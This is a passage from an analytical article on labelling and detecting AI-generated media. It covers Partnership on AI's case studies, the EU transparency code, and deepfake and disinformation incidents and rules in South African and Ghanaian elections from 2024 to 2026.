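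PAI joined the working groups for a code of practice to help companies meet the Act's labelling and marking requirements. Its paper *Advancing Transparency of AI-Generated Media in the EU Code of Practice*, written while the code was in draft, cites the case studies in support of several proposals. It uses contributors' answers about a shared visual language to support a standard icon, and Truepic's study to support a common glossary. It also suggests a public collection of case studies on labelling creative work, like those from WITNESS, D-ID and the BBC. It repeats the warning that labels may backfire, but does not mention Code for Africa.

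The first draft of the EU code asked developers to build indirect disclosure into AI models themselves, as PAI wanted and as its Framework does, but a later draft dropped this. The EU published the final code on 10 June 2026, according to CEPIC's *Code of Practice on the Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026). The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* describes the code as voluntary and credits independent experts with preparing it. PAI took part in the process, but it is hard to tell how much the case studies changed the final code.

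The final code also differs from Code for Africa's approach to newsrooms. The European Audiovisual Observatory's *European Commission publishes Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* notes that media companies can rely on their existing editorial review to qualify for an exception to the Act's disclosure duty. The exception covers published text, so it would not exempt a deepfake video.

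### Reception

Most of the public praise for the series came from people with a part in it. When the Partnership on AI (2024) released the second round, it included endorsements from Microsoft, Truepic, Thorn and Pfefferkorn, all of them contributors. The Content Authenticity Initiative published a friendly interview with Leibowicz that month. Adobe, a PAI member and supporter of the Framework, leads the initiative. Leibowicz said in the interview that Meta, Google and OpenAI had referred to the Framework in developing their policies, and that US agencies, the UN and the OECD had used PAI's guidance. These are her own claims, and she made them months before Code for Africa's study appeared.

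The Partnership on AI (PAI) also has financial ties to the industry it advises. In its review of 2025, it reports that 53% of its revenue came from companies and 47% from philanthropy. Its partners include Google, Meta and Microsoft, as well as Code for Africa and Meedan. In the same review, PAI lists the final round of case studies among the year's work. It mentions that a report by the US standards agency NIST cited a different PAI publication, but reports no citation of the case studies.

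A weakness of self-written case studies is that each organisation chooses what to reveal. Meta's account of its labelling mistake, for instance, came out more than four months after the press had covered the mistake. But the series also included criticism. Google questioned the value of simple AI labels, and Pfefferkorn and Meinhardt wrote that the Framework could do more to explain where strategies like disclosure fall short.

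Code for Africa's study has received very little independent comment, and there seems to be no outside assessment of its claim about the flag. Boucher, a blogger and satirist who is one of the few independent critics of the Framework, found its disclosure rule hard to reconcile with satire and parody. Satire often works by letting the audience take something at face value before the joke becomes clear, and a label at the start would spoil this. PAI maintains that Creators should label creative work too, but with more care. The June 2025 recommendations cite the documentary *Welcome to Chechnya*, which used a halo effect as a disclosure that suited the film.

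## Labelling and detection in African elections, 2024–2026

A fake endorsement of the MK Party by Donald Trump also appeared during South Africa's 2024 campaign. Unlike the burning flag, it could work only if people believed it, so its maker had little reason to label it. A party advertising under its own name is much more likely to label synthetic content than an anonymous forger is. How widely the lessons of the flag advertisement apply therefore depends partly on how much of each kind of content circulates.

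### How much AI content circulated in 2024

Van Damme, Findlay and Cornelissen (2024), in *Generative AI and Its Influence on South Africa's 2024 Elections*, found few examples of AI-generated disinformation and concluded that it did not appear to have had a significant effect on the election. The Friedrich Naumann Foundation, a German political foundation, published the paper. The researchers had no direct measure of whether AI content changed votes, so they used proxy indicators: the spread of AI-generated disinformation, information manipulation by foreign and domestic actors, and changes in public trust in government and the media. The incidents they identified were scattered across 2024, with a few after the vote. The fact-checker Africa Check, which they quote, also saw far less AI-powered false information than it had expected, especially coordinated campaigns. Trust in the news media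 was 57% in 2024, down from 61% in 2022 but well above the global average of 40%.

These proxies are fairly crude. National trust in the media could hold steady even if a fake misled many voters in one province, and if trust had fallen, AI would be only one of many possible causes. A count of known incidents also omits unreported ones. Van Damme and colleagues put WhatsApp use among South Africans at 96%, and note that content there can spread beyond the reach of moderators, fact-checkers and analytics tools. Their conclusion is therefore better supported for public platforms than for private messages. They also suggest that awareness of AI fakes made South Africans more resilient, but the survey they cite supports this only weakly. In it, 77% of South Africans agreed that AI makes realistic fake news easier to produce, against 74% of people worldwide.

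In *AI-Driven Disinformation and Political Influence on WhatsApp in South Africa's 2024 Elections*, Gondwe (2025) analysed 22,384 messages from 47 politically active WhatsApp groups with 6,283 users, using MyFactChecker, an AI tool that verifies claims and classifies sentiment. The disinformation relied most often on appeals to fear (41%), followed by appeals to identity (32%) and imitation of credible journalism (27%). Gondwe reports that deepfakes, emotional manipulation and the groups' ideological make-up helped false narratives spread. When someone flagged a message as false, members often dismissed the correction as propaganda or foreign interference.

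Gondwe makes AI sound more important than Van Damme and colleagues do, but the two studies do not contradict each other, since deepfakes could have been rare nationally and still effective in some political groups. Van Damme and colleagues asked whether AI had visibly affected a national election, while Gondwe asked how disinformation works inside political groups, where it is presumably more common than in a family chat. Gondwe's percentages describe kinds of persuasion, not the share of messages that AI produced, because a rumour can be frightening without AI.

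### An experiment with labelled advertisements

Wack and Parry (2025), in *Synthetic Diversity*, tested an AI label on South Africans. They studied the Cape Independence movement, which wants the Western Cape to secede and which South Africans mostly associate with the white minority. Groups linked to the movement had used AI to create non-white speakers for their campaign material. Wack and Parry recreated one of the campaign videos with three AI-generated male presenters reading the same text. One presenter was Black, one was white, and one belonged to the community that South Africa officially classifies as Coloured, which the paper calls people of colour. Half of the videos carried a note at the side of the screen that read "This video was created using AI tools."

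Wack and Parry registered their hypotheses and design in advance, then recruited 1,025 Western Cape residents through Prolific, an online survey platform, between late May and mid-July 2024. After excluding people who finished implausibly fast or very slowly, failed an attention check or had technical problems, they analysed 875 participants: 441 Black, 283 people of colour and 151 white. Of these, 745 saw a video and a control group of 130 saw none. Everyone then rated how warmly they felt towards the movement, from 0 to 100, and estimated how many of 100 residents would vote for it.

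The table gives the results as standardised coefficients, where 0 means no relationship. By convention, a p-value below 0.05 counts as statistically significant.

| Comparison | Perceived public support | Personal support |
|---|---|---|
| Black presenter instead of white (Black and white participants) | 0.07 (p = 0.10) | 0.08 (p = 0.07) |
| Presenter of the participant's own group (everyone) | 0.04 (p = 0.27) | 0.03 (p = 0.44) |
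| Presenter of the participant's own group (Black participants) | 0.12 (p = 0.03) | 0.10 (p = 0.07) |
| AI label (everyone) | 0.02 (p = 0.69) | −0.04 (p = 0.32) |
| AI label (Black participants) | −0.01 (p = 0.83) | −0.04 (p = 0.38) |

Only one of the ten results is significant. Black participants who saw a Black presenter thought the movement had slightly more public support, and with this many comparisons that could easily be chance. The paper's abstract makes a stronger claim, that speakers of the viewer's own ethnicity are more effective at winning both kinds of support.

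The label made no significant difference to either measure. Wack and Parry calculated that their comparison of Black and white presenters could reliably detect only coefficients of about 0.13 or more, so the study could have missed a small effect of the label. Participants may also have already suspected that the video was AI-generated. On a scale from 0 to 4, they rated the likelihood that AI had made it at 2.84 on average, although this average includes those who had seen the label.

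The label's wording was also limited because it disclosed the use of AI but not that the man on screen did not exist. Voters would need to know this to discount him as a sign of Black support for secession. Google raised a similar objection to labels that mention only AI. The experiment suggests that a party could comply fully with a disclosure rule and lose little of an advertisement's persuasive effect. The experiment did not measure offence, so its results don't show whether a label would have calmed the reaction to the burning flag.

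### Obstacles to labelling

On WhatsApp, a platform's correction may come too late to matter. A speaker quoted by the Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung, another German political foundation, estimated that false content in closed groups can reach many people in about five hours, while platforms usually need a day to act on a report. If Gondwe is right about how group members treat corrections, many would reject even a prompt one. A label the Creator puts in the picture itself avoids both problems, but only an honest Creator will add it.

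Platforms also seem to make less effort in Africa. Agunwa, the Africa programme manager of WITNESS, and Cobbinah, a Ghanaian news editor, write that platforms invest little in moderation, AI labelling or transparency about political advertising for African elections, compared with elections in wealthier countries. ITWeb reported that CODE, a South African group, similarly found a growing gap between the online protections for voters in highly regulated jurisdictions and those for South Africans.

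Visible labels are also easy to copy. During Ghana's 2024 election, people circulated forged "news cards", which are graphics with a headline and a media company's logo. Newsrooms responded by stamping "FAKE NEWS" across the forgeries and posting them on their official accounts. According to Agunwa and Cobbinah, politicians and their supporters then began putting the same stamp on any card they disliked, including genuine ones. The television station GHOne tried embedding recordings of politicians in its cards so audiences could hear the original words. A signed record such as Content Credentials would be harder to forge than a stamp, but it would help only if readers could see and check it.

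### Ghana's disputed video

Ghana's best-documented case from that election concerned a video that was almost certainly real. It showed Matthew Opoku Prempeh, the vice-presidential candidate of the governing New Patriotic Party, promising small-scale miners that the government would return all the excavators it had seized. The promise was damaging because illegal mining has long harmed Ghana's rivers and forests. The clip spread within minutes, and the campaign team dismissed it as doctored.

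A sign-language interpreter had translated the speech on stage, so the signing could help check the audio. GHOne asked two independent interpreters what the signs meant, but their answers differed, which added to the confusion. Journalists then compared several uploaded videos of the speech, shot from different angles. The candidate's words were the same in all of them, but the claim of manipulation persisted.

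The newsrooms lacked the tools and expertise to go further, so they turned to the Deepfakes Rapid Response Force, a network of forensic specialists run by WITNESS. Four expert teams examined the footage and none found evidence of AI manipulation. Two of the teams ran detection software, but all four relied mainly on judgement. They reasoned that AI could not yet generate a whole person from several angles with lips, voice and hand movements perfectly synchronised. Agunwa and Cobbinah report that the candidate's camp did not respond to the findings.

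That reasoning was sound for 2024 but will become less reliable as video generators improve. Agreement between separate recordings will stay reliable for longer, especially if the people who made them have no connection to one another. A finding of "no evidence of manipulation" is weaker than proof of authenticity, although here that finding and the agreement between recordings together leave little doubt.

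This was an example of the liar's dividend, which seems to be fairly common. Agunwa and Cobbinah write that a third of the cases that reached the force in 2024 involved politicians falsely dismissing authentic content as AI-generated. The force sees only cases that someone found difficult enough to refer, so the proportion among all disputed videos could be quite different. The figure also comes from WITNESS, which was describing the value of its own service.

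Full disclosure of AI content would not have helped, because there was none. PAI's proposal to record the origin of all media, including authentic footage, is more relevant, but it would have required people filming at a rally to have phones that created such records, and platforms to preserve them. Code for Africa's advice to train journalists also applies, though the case suggests training them in forensic verification as well as in the use of generative tools.

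### What detection tools can do

Some detection tools only read indirect disclosure, such as watermarks. Others are classifiers, which learn from real and synthetic examples to estimate the probability that a new file is synthetic. A classifier generally works best on material that resembles its training examples. Messaging apps compress images and video, which can remove the fine detail that a classifier relies on. Its estimates can also be less reliable for languages, accents and faces that were rare in its training data.

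The African fact-checking organisation Dubawa found similar problems with tools for detecting manipulated audio, which vary in effectiveness. Some of the paid tools are robust but too expensive for many newsrooms. Audio inside a video takes even longer to check. This gap is serious because, according to Agunwa and Cobbinah, people use deceptive audio as a weapon in the last hours before a vote, when a newsroom has no time to wait for outside help. WITNESS planned to extend its support to elections in Gabon in 2025 and Uganda in 2026.

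### South Africa's rules for the 2026 local elections

South Africa next voted on 4 November 2026, in local elections. The chairperson of its Electoral Commission, Mosotho Moepya, had warned in February of a shift from national falsehoods to "ward-specific deceptions" made with generative AI (SAnews, *IEC flags generative AI and hyper-local disinformation as risk*, 2026). Fact-checkers with limited staff would probably find a fake about a ward candidate harder to notice than one about the president.

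In a May interview with Daily Maverick, the commission said that it could not force platforms to disclose, and that the rules covered parties and candidates but not online influencers. Parties could therefore get around the rules by working through influencers who did not reveal the connection.

On 4 September the commission adopted a Disinformation Code, in force until the results were declared. According to the Electoral Commission of South Africa's *Electoral Commission introduces new Disinformation Code ahead of 2026 Local Government Elections* (2026), parties and candidates had to label AI-generated content clearly before distributing it, label political advertising so the public could tell who was behind it, and correct false information within 36 hours of becoming aware of it. The code covered paid and unpaid communication, online and offline. It also applied to anyone acting on a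 party's instruction or for reward, which addressed part of the influencer problem. It carried the same sanctions as the main electoral code and permitted satire and parody within the limits of protected speech.

South Africa thus turned a version of Code for Africa's first recommendation into a binding rule for political Creators, though the commission's statement does not mention the case study. The June draft, the Electoral Commission of South Africa's *Electoral Code of Conduct on Countering Disinformation in the Local Government Elections* (2026), was closer to PAI's approach in one respect. It asked for labels on all synthetic content, "including AI-generated content", but the appropriate marking depended on the content's purpose, its likely consequences, how much of it was synthetic and the risk of confusion about its authenticity. Under that wording, an animated flag would have needed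 some marking whatever software produced it. The commission's September summary mentions only AI-generated content, so the uncertainty about how the DA made its flag would matter again.

Beyond labelling, the draft barred parties from using audio, images or video to deceptively impersonate another person, with or without AI, and from discrediting legitimate reporting by wrongly calling it false. The second ban covers what the campaign team did in Ghana.

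Survey results support the decision to put these duties on parties instead of voters. Adivhaho Ramaite of the Institute for Security Studies, an African research organisation, cites the commission's survey in allAfrica's *Local Elections Will Test Voters' Ability to Spot Fake News* (2026). The share of respondents who felt confident about recognising fake news fell from 62% in 2023 to 52% in 2025/26, and only 18% said they regularly checked election information before liking or sharing it. Ramaite argues, much as Code for Africa does, that citizens cannot be solely responsible for verification. The survey also found that 71% relied on television for voting information and 23% on social media, so broadcasters' standards still matter. The broadcaster Newzroom Afrika told the institute that it labels fabricated AI content as fake.

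### Incidents in the 2026 campaign

In August, before the code took effect, the ANC in Ekurhuleni, a large municipality east of Johannesburg, posted a one-minute video that appeared to show two DA politicians, former mayor Tania Campbell and mayoral candidate Khathu Rasilingwane. The Citizen's *DA slams ANC over parody of Tania Campbell and Ekurhuleni mayoral candidate* (2026) describes the characters discussing what to offer a controversial businessman in return for VIP protection. The Campbell character proposes giving him emergency-services contracts and says she will deny services to wards that did not vote for the party. The clip ends in cackling. The newspaper called it a parody, while the DA called it an AI-generated fabrication and said it would complain to the commission.

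eNCA's *'He's already in trouble'* reported the complaint. A DA representative said that Kgosi Maepa, who had opened the treason case over the burning flag and now hoped to become mayor of Tshwane, had shared the video. Another party, ActionSA, complained separately that Maepa had repeatedly spread disinformation about Tshwane's mayor. It is unclear whether the commission has ruled on either complaint.

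A label on the Ekurhuleni video would have shown viewers that the two women never had this conversation. But the DA also objected that the video made the party's politicians look corrupt and racist, which a labelled parody can also do. The code leaves this problem unsolved because it requires labels and protects satire but does not make clear where satire ends.

A second case came nine days before the vote, when Renaldo Gouws, a former DA member of parliament who had joined the Freedom Front Plus, posted an image of Ramaphosa leaning from a car and throwing cash to people at the roadside. The caption mentioned blatant video evidence. Kirsten Cosser of Africa Check traced the image to the thumbnail of a YouTube video in Gouws's name (allAfrica, *Ignore AI-Generated Image of ANC Leader Ramaphosa*, 2026). The video showed a convoy of official cars and then a news clip in which Ramaphosa appeared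 to pay an elderly woman R2,000 for knitted jerseys, but it did not contain the scene in the image.

Cosser also noticed misshapen banknotes and hands and inconsistent lighting, and the online detector SynthID gave a high probability that the image had been made or edited with AI. Tracing the source would have exposed the problem without the detector. By then others had shared the image with no disclaimer, and allAfrica carried the article on 5 November, the day after the vote. The code would have applied to Gouws only as a candidate or as someone acting for a party or candidate, and it did not apply to ordinary users who shared the image.

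Some misleading posts involved no synthetic media, so no AI label would have applied. In ITWeb's *IEC tool flags misinformation spread on socials* (2026), chief electoral officer Sy Mamabolo described people posting videos of election staff without context and claiming something improper was happening.

Members of the public could report such posts to Real411, the commission's complaints platform. According to SAnews' *LGE 2026* (2026), a committee first checks whether a complaint is within its scope. A sub-committee then decides what to do and can refer the complaint to the police, the commission or the Electoral Court. This process gives people a fair hearing and a right of appeal, but it is unlikely to move faster than posts spread on WhatsApp.

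By 20 October the commission had received more than 700 complaints, many about misused photographs and AI-generated content (Patel, 2026, *IEC receives over 700 election misinformation complaints*). ITWeb's election-week article gives a total of 34, presumably for a shorter period. Of those 34, X accounted for 58.8%, TikTok for 23.5%, and Facebook and WhatsApp for 8.8% each. Only three complaints were about WhatsApp, probably because outsiders see so little of its content.

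In October the commission renewed a partnership with Google, Meta, Microsoft, TikTok and Moxii Africa (formerly Media Monitoring Africa). Mamabolo said the partnership gave the commission direct access to the platforms and allowed immediate action. X was not among the companies named and, according to TechCentral (2026), had also stayed out of the 2024 agreement. The platform that drew the most complaints in election week also labelled AI content using its own detection rather than users' declarations.
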